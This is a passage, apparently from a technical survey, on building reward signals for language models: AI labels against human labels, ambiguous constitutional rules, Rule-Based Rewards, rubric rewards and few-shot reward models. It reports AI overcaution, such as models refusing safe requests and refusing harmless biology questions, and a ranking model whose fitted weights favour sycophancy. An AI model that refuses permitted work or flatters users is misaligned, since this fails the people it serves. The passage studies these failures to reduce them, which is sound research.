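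Adding principles does not necessarily help. In the rewriting stage of Constitutional AI, the number of principles did not significantly affect how harmless the rewrites were, although more principles made them more varied. *C3AI* (2025) describes a method that selected 15 from 58 of Anthropic's principles before training, and four of the 15 still concerned cultural sensitivity.

### AI labels compared with human labels

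*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google study, isolated the effect of replacing human labels with AI labels, which neither Anthropic study did. The researchers trained pairs of small models that differed only in whether people or the much larger PaLM 2 L had labelled the preference pairs, then asked human evaluators to judge the models' outputs.

| Human evaluation | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
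|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the AI-label model's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time, which is effectively a tie. Its 88% harmlessness rate counts needless refusals as successes, because evaluators marked each reply only as harmless or harmful. Such a measure can mislead. Kundu and colleagues' evasive model also scored as the most harmless of their three on a scale that did not penalise evasiveness.

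Although the results were similar, the AI and human labels often differed. With the best prompts, PaLM 2 L agreed with human labels on 78% of summary pairs, 72% of harmlessness pairs and 69% of helpfulness pairs. People agreed with one another on 73 to 77% of the summary pairs, so 78% is about as high as one could expect. In the dialogue tasks, the model disagreed with the human label on roughly three pairs in ten, and we cannot tell from the win rates whether those disagreements were scattered or all went in the same direction.

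The quality of the labels depended more on the feedback model than on its instructions. On summaries, agreement rose from 62.7% with the smallest PaLM 2 model to 73.8% with a larger one and 78.0% with the largest. Replacing a basic question with detailed rating instructions raised agreement by 1.3 points on summaries and made almost no difference on the dialogue tasks. Two solved examples raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1%, but examples slightly lowered it on the other two tasks. The models also tended to favour a reply because of its position, so Lee and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They estimated that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

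They also tried training without a reward model. Instead, a language model rated each new reply from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average rating, weighted by the probability it gave to each number. Evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries 60% of the time over those from a model trained with a reward model and the same small labeller. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from replies written early in training, so its scores become less accurate as the model being trained changes. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers now also use language models as judges for evaluation and for rewards based on rubrics.

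### How labellers fill the gaps

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a person prefers one reply with the probability that a model does. It leaves open how closely the two match and how any bias affects training. When the principles are general, the human judgement may also differ from what the developer wanted.

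Some OpenAI annotators favoured replies with a US suicide hotline number. Mu and colleagues blame this sort of error on underspecified instructions, which leave annotators to rely on their own biases.

A feedback model could easily make the same mistake. Suppose one reply to the French user gives the American number and the other offers only sympathy. A model told to choose the less harmful reply may well pick the first. Anthropic drew a different principle for each pair, which evens out quirks of wording, but a principle that favors what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say doesn't specify which country's number to give. If the feedback model assumes an American user, it will probably do so under every principle. Rule 2 of the self-harm page addresses this by requiring a crisis service the user can reach.

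*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* distinguishes gaps of this kind from clashes between principles. Principles are in consensus on a pair when they all favour the same reply, in conflict when at least two favour different replies, and indifferent when none favours either. The labeller has to use discretion under conflict and indifference. More specific principles can reduce conflict, but they may also increase indifference because each one applies to fewer pairs. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* found that conflict and indifference are common in the data used to train models, and that annotators disagree even when the principles are in consensus. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* attributes the disagreements under consensus to annotators misreading or ignoring the text, which rewording would not entirely prevent.

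### Ambiguous rules and weak graders

When graders disagree about a rule, the rule may be ambiguous or some graders may apply it poorly. The stress test by Zhang and colleagues offers some evidence about which is the cause. Each request set two values, drawn at random from a list of 3,307, against each other. Twelve models from four companies answered, and a grader scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value. The models differed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

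Some of the splits were between models from different companies. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini to prioritize emotional depth, and the OpenAI models and Grok to prioritize efficiency. A feedback model with such a preference would probably pass it on through its labels. Other splits were unrelated to interpretation. For example, Claude 4 Opus refused some harmless biology questions because of a separate filter, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

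Zhang and colleagues also looked at why their three graders so often disagreed about whether a reply complied with OpenAI's specification. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the reply supplied one. o3 passed it because it contained no falsehoods. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out well-established theories sacrificed accuracy. The specification requires factual accuracy but doesn't state whether an omission violates it. In another case, o3 failed a reply about how banks assess loans because it lacked a disclaimer, while Claude 4 Sonnet passed it. The researchers concluded that most disagreements came from different readings of the specification, not from mistakes. This conclusion rests on their own judgement of the cases, and Claude 4 Sonnet did fail more replies overall, 48% against about 36% for each of the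 others.

Agreement can also hide gaps in the specification. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five OpenAI models refused to explain homemade firearms. Some suggested safer ways to stay protected and others offered no alternative, but all passed the compliance check. Preference labels rank replies, and the specification didn't help the graders decide which of these was better.

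*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested the wording of rules more directly. The researchers turned 56 principles from Claude's earlier constitution into requirements and had five open models (27 to 70 billion parameters) judge whether replies in real conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented on more than half the replies. For two rules, one on universal equality and one on desiring only humanity's benefit, at least one model dissented on over 85% of them.

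It takes only one dissenter among the five models to produce a disagreement, so occasional mistakes could cause many of them. If every reply had a right answer and each model missed it at random 13% of the time, at least one model would dissent on half the replies. Reaching 85% would require each model to be wrong 32% of the time, so carelessness is a much less plausible explanation for the two worst rules. Some of that disagreement probably comes from how He and colleagues rewrote the principles. For instance, Anthropic's originals ask which of two replies better supports equality, while the rewritten rule requires a reply to "clearly recognize" a right to it. Many conversations have nothing to do with equality, and it is unclear whether a reply about, say, a spreadsheet breaks such a rule.

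The team then kept the grader fixed and changed the wording of the rules. They gave one model 12 different instructions for reading rules, based on methods that courts use for statutes, such as sticking to the literal text or following its purpose. They measured disagreement among the 12 readings by entropy, which is 0 when all agree, about 0.41 when one differs and 1 when they split evenly. A second model rewrote the five most disputed rules to lower the entropy. The table condenses the rules and shows averages over 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

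| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and reputation | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
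| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Because the model stayed the same, the fall in entropy must come from the wording. This is the best evidence here that ambiguous rules cause disagreement. Weak graders are a separate problem, as the 15-point gap in agreement between the smallest and largest PaLM 2 models shows. A developer can tell the two problems apart by changing the rule's wording and the grader one at a time.

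Lower entropy does not make a rule better, though. A cake recipe fails the original first rule, read literally, because it does nothing to oppose torture. It passes the revised rule, but so may a reply that stays neutral while a user defends torture. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements may still miss what the rule's writers intended.

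Giving all the graders the same method of reading the rules is less intrusive than changing the rules. On the five rules that most divided the panel of open models, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no method. How much a method helped varied by rule. By default, all five models tended to read rules broadly, so a developer who wants a literal reading should ask for it.

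### The case for judgement and the case for rules

Anthropic has moved towards leaving more to the model's judgement. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a constitution, which *In Claude We Trust?* (Shany, 2026) reports is 84 pages long. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic explains that it relies mainly on cultivating good judgement rather than on giving the model clear rules and decision procedures. Claude uses the constitution to construct synthetic training data, and *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that it is also used to rank responses.

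The argument for judgement is that no list anticipates every case. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude had struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations. According to The Decoder, Anthropic responded by explaining why certain behaviour matters as well as what the model should do. For example, under the self-harm page's broad definition of a method, a literal grader would mark down an accurate answer to the nurse who asks at what dose a painkiller becomes dangerous. A grader given the rule's purpose, which is to keep dangerous details from people at risk, could take her job into account. Relying on judgement is also more reasonable now than in 2023, when using general principles required the largest model Anthropic tested.

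Mu and colleagues argue the opposite, that a deployed system needs detailed decisions about which requests to refuse and in what style. The principle "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves those decisions to the model. A gentle refusal and a contemptuous one may both keep a dangerous method from the user, but the self-harm page allows only the gentle one. Explicit rules also make labels easier to check. Shany raises a related worry, asking what is lost when the new constitution does not name human rights explicitly, especially in settings such as surveillance and armed conflict. The earlier principles named privacy and freedom of expression.

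The hotline error suggests that explanations can partly replace rules. The annotators presumably knew that other countries have their own crisis lines, so explaining that the number is there for the user to call tonight might have been enough. But even a more capable labeller may not choose the default the developer had in mind. If the developer has already decided the answer, it is safer to write it down. Anthropic does this too in its constitution, which defines terms, gives examples, ranks priorities and sets hard constraints, including a ban on helping with bioweapons.

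Even a document as detailed as Claude's constitution does not specify how much each consideration should count when two of them conflict. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) therefore breaks the constitution into 329 separately scored items, whose weights a developer can inspect and change.

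## Rewards built from separately graded rules

A feedback model that picks the better of two replies weighs tact, safety and usefulness together, and the developer sees only its choice. If a grader scores each quality separately instead, the developer can combine the scores using readable weights. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards (Mu et al., 2024) work this way. The team had noticed that language models answer a narrow question, such as whether a reply contains an apology, more accurately than they rate a reply against a long written policy.

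### Splitting a written policy into criteria

Mu and colleagues wrote 21 criteria, which they call propositions. Each is a true-or-false statement about a reply, for example that it apologises, criticises the user's values, or contains disallowed content. The grader receives a description of the written policy, a few solved examples, the conversation and one criterion, and must answer yes or no. A program uses the probabilities of the two answers to give each criterion a score between 0 and 1.

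The same criterion can count for or against a reply, depending on the request. OpenAI's sample policy sorts requests into three types. The model should answer safe requests. It should give a "hard refusal" to requests for criminal advice, with a brief apology, a statement that it can't help, and nothing more. It should give users who want to harm themselves a "soft refusal" that acknowledges how they feel. The rules therefore require a reply to a suicidal user to encourage seeking professional help, but they count that encouragement against a reply to someone who wants malware.

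Ranking rules then sort replies into five classes: ideal, acceptable with style flaws, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed content. The probability of each class is the product of the probabilities of its defining criteria, rescaled so that the five add up to 1. The reward uses the probabilities of both the criteria and the classes, a total of 18 to 23 numbers per reply, depending on the type of request.

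These rules would need editing to fit the self-harm page. OpenAI's ideal soft refusal lists no resources, which avoids giving a hotline for the wrong country but also omits the crisis service that rule 2 of the page requires. The hypothetical developer would have to replace the criterion against listing resources with one that requires naming a service the user can reach.

### Fitting the weights

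The rules don't replace the ordinary reward model. OpenAI already had one trained on human judgements of helpfulness, with no unsafe requests in its data, and added the rules to its score:

R_total(x, y) = R_helpful(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Nφ_N(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, each φ is one of the numbers from the grader, and each w is a weight. To find the weights, the team needed replies whose correct order it already knew, so it asked a model trained only for helpfulness to write them. For a request that deserves a hard refusal, the model wrote one perfect refusal, two refusals with random faults such as a judgemental tone, and one reply with the disallowed content. The team's graders and other filters checked each reply for the intended traits, and the model tried again when a reply lacked them. This produced four replies for each of about 6,700 prompts, with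 no human rating.

An optimiser then chooses the weights that minimise a hinge loss. For every two replies a and b to the same prompt where a ranks above b, the loss is

max(0, 1 + R_total(x, b) − R_total(x, a))

and the optimiser minimises the average over all such pairs. The loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1 point, so unlike the Bradley-Terry loss it stops pushing after that.

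In case F on the self-harm page, for example, a user asks for the least painful method. The table shows three possible replies with four criteria and leaves out the class probabilities. All the numbers are invented.

| | Weight | Gentle refusal | Contemptuous refusal | Describes a method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Declines the request | +0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
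| Reproaches the user | −1.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Acknowledges the feeling | +1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Describes a method | −3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Total reward | | 1.6 | −0.2 | −1.1 |

With all weights at zero, only the helpfulness reward counts, which puts the three replies in exactly the wrong order and gives an average loss of 1.73. The weights shown put them in the right order. The gentle refusal scores 1.8 higher than the contemptuous refusal and 2.7 higher than the reply with a method, so those pairs have no loss. The contemptuous refusal scores only 0.9 higher than the reply with a method, which leaves a loss of 0.1 on that pair. Changing the last weight from −3.0 to −3.1 removes that loss.

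Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type of request are enough. But the weights have to suit the scale of the helpfulness reward. When Mu and colleagues set them by hand, from +1 for the ideal class to −1 for disallowed content, a medium-sized model refused in the ideal style only 2.9% of the time when it should have given a hard refusal. Multiplying these weights by ten raised the rate to 67.5%, and fitting the weights instead raised it to 76.7%.

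### What 518 labelled replies achieved

The researchers used the human labels to check the grader. They marked each criterion true or false for 518 synthetic replies, then reworded the grader's instructions until its answers matched. These replies are a trusted set, meaning a small set labelled by people who know the specification. If the researchers marked only the criteria relevant to each type of request, they made about 7,600 yes-or-no judgements. They also used an existing moderation model to find and sort the prompts.

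Only the largest grader, "Large", graded well. It was similar in size to GPT-4, and the others were trained with a small fraction of its compute.

| Grader | Compute relative to Large | All criteria | "States that it can't comply" | "Complies fully" | "Uses threatening language" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSmall | 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.6% | 37.0% | 2.9% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 94.4% | 61.8% | 97.6% |
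| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 64.6% | 97.7% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 98.3% | 82.9% | 99.6% |

Medium did far worse than Small at recognising a refusal, which the averages don't show. This suggests that Medium was confused by its instructions, which had been tuned for a better model. The high scores on threats are probably less impressive than they look. XSmall seems to have answered yes nearly every time and was right for 2.9% of replies, so a grader that always answered no would have scored about 97%. The team also measured accuracy on the set it had used for tuning, which inflates the scores a little. Models trained with larger graders over-refused less often and were about as safe.

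For comparison, OpenAI had experienced annotators rate four replies to each safety prompt. It trained a reward model on these roughly 27,000 ratings and the helpfulness data. Members of the research team then judged the three resulting models without knowing which was which. The prompts included 283 safe requests and 70 that called for a hard refusal.

| Safety training | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
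|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it counts an unsafe reply and a needless refusal as equally bad. Many developers would weigh them differently, and one who cared mostly about safety could reasonably prefer the model trained on human ratings. Rule-Based Rewards beat the model with no safety training by only 1.3 points on F1, which is within the margin of error. The benefit is clearer on harder prompts. On 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, OpenAI's automatic grader found no disallowed content in 69% of replies from the model without safety training, 96% with Rule-Based Rewards and 99.8% with human ratings.

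Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to 518 rated replies and trained a medium-sized model on it. The model avoided disallowed content in 94.9% of its replies, about the same as a model of that size trained with Rule-Based Rewards (94.5%). But it answered only 71.5% of safe requests, compared with 93.7% for the Rule-Based Rewards model, and gave the ideal style of hard refusal 1.2% of the time, compared with 76.7%. The paper's appendix appears to swap two column headings, so these figures follow the order that fits its main results. The comparison is rough because different annotators labelled the two sets.

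With the full set of human ratings, the same medium-sized model answered only 75.3% of safe requests. Fifty times as many ratings barely reduced over-refusal, so the cause was probably what the ratings covered. An earlier version of the human data had produced the model that refused every safe request, because it contained too few low-ranked refusals. Rule-Based Rewards avoid this failure because no reward model has to infer the rule from examples. When the model being trained refuses a safe request, the grader detects the refusal and the reward drops. Combining the rules with the overcautious reward model raised the share of safe requests answered from 75.3% to 91.7%.

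Human ratings did better on style, however. The medium-sized model gave the ideal hard refusal 93.8% of the time when trained on all of the ratings, 17 points more than when trained with the rules. Soft refusals, which the self-harm page needs, were also poor at first. They improved when the team trained the model on about four times as many prompts of that type, so the model needed enough prompts as well as a correct reward.

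### Rubrics written for each prompt

OpenAI could write one list of criteria for all refusals because good refusals are much alike. Good answers to medical questions have less in common, so researchers have since had language models write a separate rubric for each prompt. The usual reward is a weighted share of the criteria that the reply meets:

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

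Each c is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria counts no more than one with seven. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the data-labelling company Scale AI, used this formula. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers to about 40,000 medical and science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric.

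One question is about a man whose blood has become dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives a dose of 780 mEq of bicarbonate, but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours. The table shows a condensed version of the rubric, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave each category, and the scores for two invented replies.

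| Criterion | Category | Weight | Recommends all 780, with working | Recommends 150, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | Important | 0.7 | No | No |
| Shows the sum, then lowers the dose | Important | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | Yes | No |
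| Notes that the case is severe | Optional | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids giving the full dose with no warning | Pitfall | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | | 2.0 / 5.3 = 0.38 | 1.9 / 5.3 = 0.36 |

The reply with five times the recommended dose scores slightly higher because showing its working earns more points than giving the correct dose. The formula still counts the other points when the dose is wrong.

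Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This method did best overall. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but potentially brittle. On HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written criteria, a model trained with the single rating scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on ratings given without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%.

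Another experiment on HealthBench shows how much of the gain comes from the reference answers. All five rewards below are single ratings and were used to train the same small model (Qwen2.5-7B).

| What the grader saw besides the question and reply | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
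| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from the reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on the reference answer added 12. A developer with a few good answers can therefore get rubrics about as useful as human-written ones, at least in medicine. Rubrics helped weak graders more than strong ones. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "is concise" and "contains correct information", did worse than prompt-specific rubrics because it missed what each question required.

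The weights had little effect on the HealthBench score, and the choice of criteria seems to have mattered more. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test of whether splitting up the judgement helps. The researchers had small models write replies of varying quality to a request. A larger model then listed the ways those replies could fail and turned the list into yes-or-no questions, each with a weight from 0 to 100. The larger model scored two new replies on each question 25 times. Where code could check a question, such as whether a text contains a given word, a short program also contributed to the score. The reply with the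 higher weighted average was labelled as preferred, and the researchers trained directly on these preference pairs without a separate reward model.

For comparison, the same larger model scored replies 25 times with no checklist. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed after training on each set of pairs. FollowBench and InFoBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions. Skywork is a leading reward model.

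| Source of preference pairs | FollowBench (all constraints met) | InFoBench | AlpacaEval (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.4 | 78.1 | 33.5 |
| Larger model, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 28.8 |
| Larger model with checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 44.8 |

Training with the checklist improved the model's instruction following by 4 to 6 points, while training without it made the model slightly worse. Both used the same grader, so the checklist questions must account for the difference. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, since Skywork was much better on general requests.

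These checklists are also poor at judging safety. Their scores favored the better reply in 71% of safety comparisons on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 93% for Skywork. Viswanathan and colleagues say they did not intend their method to replace safety training. A checklist drawn from a user's request will normally reward doing what the user asked. For case F on the self-harm page, one item would probably be whether the reply names a painless method. Safety criteria therefore have to come from another source, such as a written policy.

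Dozens of variants have followed. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists methods that learn how to combine the scores, revise the criteria during training, or apply separate criteria to each stage of a task. Another survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work in which combining rubric rewards for open questions with program-checked answers for closed ones worked better than using either alone.

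### Claude's constitution as 329 criteria

Gaebler and colleagues applied the idea to a general specification in September 2026. Their 329 criteria come from Claude's constitution, which Claude Opus 4.7 split into sections and turned into separately scored behaviours. Each criterion has a definition, a scale, the passage it comes from and notes for the grader. The team revised the list over several rounds so that a higher score always meant more of one behaviour. For example, they split "political balance" into two criteria, one for how fully a reply argues the left-wing case and one for the right-wing case, because a single score would not distinguish a reply that argues both sides from one that argues neither.

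A grader cannot detect some behaviours from a single reply. Praise for a poem, for example, may be sincere or sycophantic. For three criteria, including sycophancy and discrimination, the grader therefore removes a detail from the prompt, such as the user's opinion or a person's gender, obtains a new reply, and scores how much the substance changes.

Most of the 329 criteria rarely came up in the experiments, so the researchers used the 89 that varied enough to be informative or that they wanted to adjust. They set the starting weights from AI rankings. Each of three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) read the whole constitution and picked the best of several replies, then the best of the rest, until it had ranked them all. The weights are the ones that make these choices most likely under the formula

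P(a is picked next) = exp(r(a)) / (sum of exp(r) over the replies still left)

where r is the weighted sum of the 89 scores. With two replies left, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The team then changed selected weights and trained the models without reinforcement learning. For each prompt, it picked the reply with the highest reward from a fixed pool and fine-tuned the model to imitate it. The model never produced new replies for the reward to score, which makes the method easier to study but a much less demanding test of the reward.

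Shifting weight from liberal to conservative arguments made all three models' answers more conservative, including on seven topics kept out of training, such as abortion and guns. Gemma and Qwen could reach or pass both ends of the political range found among existing models. Increasing the weight on helpfulness made replies more helpful but also more harmful. That test used requests for which the more helpful of two replies was also less safe, so changing the weight could only trade one quality for the other. The two adjustments were mostly independent, although a higher helpfulness weight made some of the most conservative versions more liberal, especially Gemma's. General abilities stayed broadly stable, though some fine-tuned models scored below the originals.

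The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, even though Gemma had been given the constitution when it ranked replies, and the constitution discourages sycophancy. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The researchers added a penalty for sycophancy and tested the models by asking them to rate the same text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially for all three models, including on a kind of writing not used in training. The penalty also covered leaning against the user's opinion, so a model could not score well just by being contrary.

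A developer can prevent such surprises by constraining the signs of the weights before fitting. Weights for desirable behaviours must then be positive or zero, those for undesirable behaviours must be negative or zero, and the rankings determine their sizes. Gaebler and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their experiments with these constraints on every criterion except the two political ones.

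Their last test used deliberately corrupted labels. Given a person with a male or female name, the models recommended either a job held mostly by women or one held mostly by men. The researchers flipped a growing share, from none to all, of the preferences that went against the gender stereotype. Ordinary reward models trained on these labels passed the bias on to the language models, where it also spread to film recommendations. With the rubric, the share of stereotyped recommendations hardly changed, even without sign constraints.

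The rubric was resistant to the bias because its criteria could barely express it. One criterion measures whether a person's gender changes the recommendation, but none records which gender benefits, so no weight can directly favour the stereotype. The same restriction would also block a legitimate preference that the criteria can't express. The comparison also somewhat favoured the rubric, because the researchers fitted its weights to the corrupted job preferences together with clean rankings from the other three tests, but fine-tuned the ordinary reward models only on the job preferences.

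### How much control the weights give

Separate criteria make some errors easier to find and fix than in an ordinary reward model, where the same errors would be spread over billions of parameters. OpenAI could see that its grader was weakest at judging full compliance, and Gaebler and colleagues could see a reward for sycophancy before training on it. Fixing these errors required no new preference labels.

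The weights can be misleading even though they are visible, because several of the 89 criteria probably overlap. When two scores rise and fall together, the fitting procedure has little basis for deciding how much weight each should get. Gemma's positive weight on sycophancy, for example, might partly reflect some other quality of the replies it ranked highly. The steering results are better evidence than the weights because they show what happens when a weight changes, but they cover only a few criteria.

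A weighted sum also lets good features offset forbidden ones. Suppose a warm reply declines but hints at a method, and the grader gives "describes a method" a probability of 0.3. With the weights from the worked refusal, the hint subtracts 0.9 points and acknowledging the user's feeling adds 0.9. The reply therefore gets the same score as a curt refusal with no hint, although rule 3 of the self-harm page forbids the hint however kind the reply is.

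With a much larger penalty, the grader's small errors can determine which reply wins. At −30, a harmless reply to which the grader wrongly assigns a probability of 0.05 loses 1.5 points, more than it could gain by being kind. Gaebler and colleagues included settings with an "infinite" weight, in which they first kept only the replies that scored best on the chosen criterion, then chose among those using the other weights. This gives the criterion strict priority, although a grading error can still eliminate a good reply. Viswanathan and colleagues define an acceptable reply as one that passes every item on the checklist, but they rank replies by a weighted average, so a reply can fail an item and still win. For rules without exceptions, such as the constitution's ban on helping with bioweapons, a separate veto fits the specification better than a weight.

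The right weight can also depend on the situation. OpenAI used different rules for each type of request, but this relied on the moderation model to sort requests correctly. Human labellers chose a different category for 15% of the prompts the model marked as safe to answer. On those prompts, the reward could penalise a refusal that the written policy called for, which may be one reason why models trained with Rule-Based Rewards were slightly less safe than those trained with human ratings. A grader that reads the whole rubric and gives one rating can adapt to context, and can give an answer with a wrong dose a low rating whatever else the answer gets right. But the developer then loses the readable weights and must again trust the grader's overall judgement.

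Developers also control only the behaviour they have written criteria for. Mu and colleagues expect their method to be harder to apply to qualities such as what makes an essay good, and suggest leaving these to a reward model trained on human preferences. Behaviour that the criteria omit can still change during training. Gaebler and colleagues warn that pressure on the listed behaviours may shift to unlisted ones. Their method chooses from a fixed pool, so it doesn't show how the rubric would hold up under reinforcement learning.

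## Reward models from a handful of examples

Some qualities are hard to write as criteria but easy to recognise. A clinician may know which of two replies to a suicidal user is gentler without being able to define gentleness. If she judges eight pairs of replies, her choices alone won't be enough for a developer to build a reward model for gentleness, because too many other qualities could explain them.

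### Why eight comparisons are not enough

Some yes-or-no features, such as which reply has more commas, have nothing to do with quality. If such a feature points to one reply in every pair, and is equally likely to point to the better or the worse one, the chance that it matches the clinician's choice in all eight pairs is 1 in 2^8, or 1 in 256. Out of 1,000 such features, about four would therefore match all eight choices by luck. With only two preference pairs, as on the self-harm page, about 250 would match.

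Twenty comparisons would probably eliminate all 1,000 irrelevant features, but a reward can depend on several features at once. There are 166 million ways to choose three features and follow their majority vote, and about 158 of these combinations would fit 20 comparisons by chance. A neural network can express far more rules. Labelling mistakes make the correct rule even harder to identify. If the clinician errs on one pair in ten, even the correct feature matches all eight choices only 43% of the time. If one mismatch is allowed, about 35 irrelevant features would also fit.

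A method therefore needs prior knowledge about which features are likely to matter. If the correct feature is added to the list and all 1,001 are treated as equally likely, its probability after eight error-free comparisons is 1 / (1 + 3.9), or about 20%. If it starts out 100 times as likely as any other single feature, the same eight comparisons raise its probability from 9% to 96%. The methods below differ mainly in where they get this prior knowledge.

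### Examples in a grader's prompt

A language model has already learned roughly what words like "stubborn" and "polite" mean. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used this knowledge to train small game-playing agents with rewards from GPT-3. They gave GPT-3 a prompt containing the user's examples, a description of the task and a description of what the agent had just done. GPT-3 answered whether the behaviour was what the user wanted, and a program converted "yes" to a reward of 1 and "no" to 0. Training changed only the agent's weights, not GPT-3's.

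In one task, the agent received offers to split a sum of money and had to learn which ones its user would reject, such as any below 30%. With ten labelled examples, GPT-3 did about as well as a small supervised model trained on the same ten. With one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate while the supervised model got worse. Removing the explanation cut GPT-3's accuracy by about 32 points.

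In a harder task, agents negotiated over books, hats and balls in a style that the user specified with three explained examples. Agents trained on GPT-3's rewards were 46 points more accurate on average than agents trained on the supervised model's rewards, and came within 4 points of agents trained on the true reward. The supervised model needed hundreds more examples to label as accurately as GPT-3. However, the comparison is uneven because only GPT-3 saw the explanations, and one of them, "Yes, because she suggested different proposals", nearly states the rule for a "versatile" negotiator.

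The versatile style also shows that accurate labels can make a poor reward. The supervised model labelled 96% of negotiations "no". About 70% of its agent's negotiations deserved a "no", so the model was about as accurate as GPT-3. But its agent received almost no reward for the right behaviour and failed to learn it.

More recent tests of examples in prompts are less encouraging. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) both measured how often a model picks the better of two replies, with and without examples.

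| Model | Test | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Average of four benchmarks | 81.8% | 79.3% (5 examples) |
| Qwen3-32B | Average of four benchmarks | 82.5% | 81.5% (5 examples) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Average of four benchmarks | 86.3% | 85.2% (5 examples) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RewardBench | 72.0% | 74.6% (8 examples) |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | RewardBench | 57.9% | 50.7% (8 examples) |

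Four of the five models performed worse with examples. Lee and colleagues had similarly mixed results with PaLM 2. One likely reason is that these benchmarks cover chat, code, mathematics and safety, so a few pairs add little to what the model has already learned about good answers and may interfere with it. Kwon and colleagues' examples, by contrast, all illustrated a single concept.

### Steering a model's activations

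The examples can also be used to change a model's internal computations without changing its weights. A language model's attention heads carry information from one part of a text to another, and the numbers they output are called activations. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* turns each labelled example into a question about which reply is better, or whether a single reply meets a criterion. It records every head's activations at the end of the question and averages them over the examples. It then searches for the heads where inserting these averages most improves the model's judgements on labelled validation examples. The reward for a new reply is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the reply meets the criterion, with the averages inserted at those heads.

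These are the results on RewardBench with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

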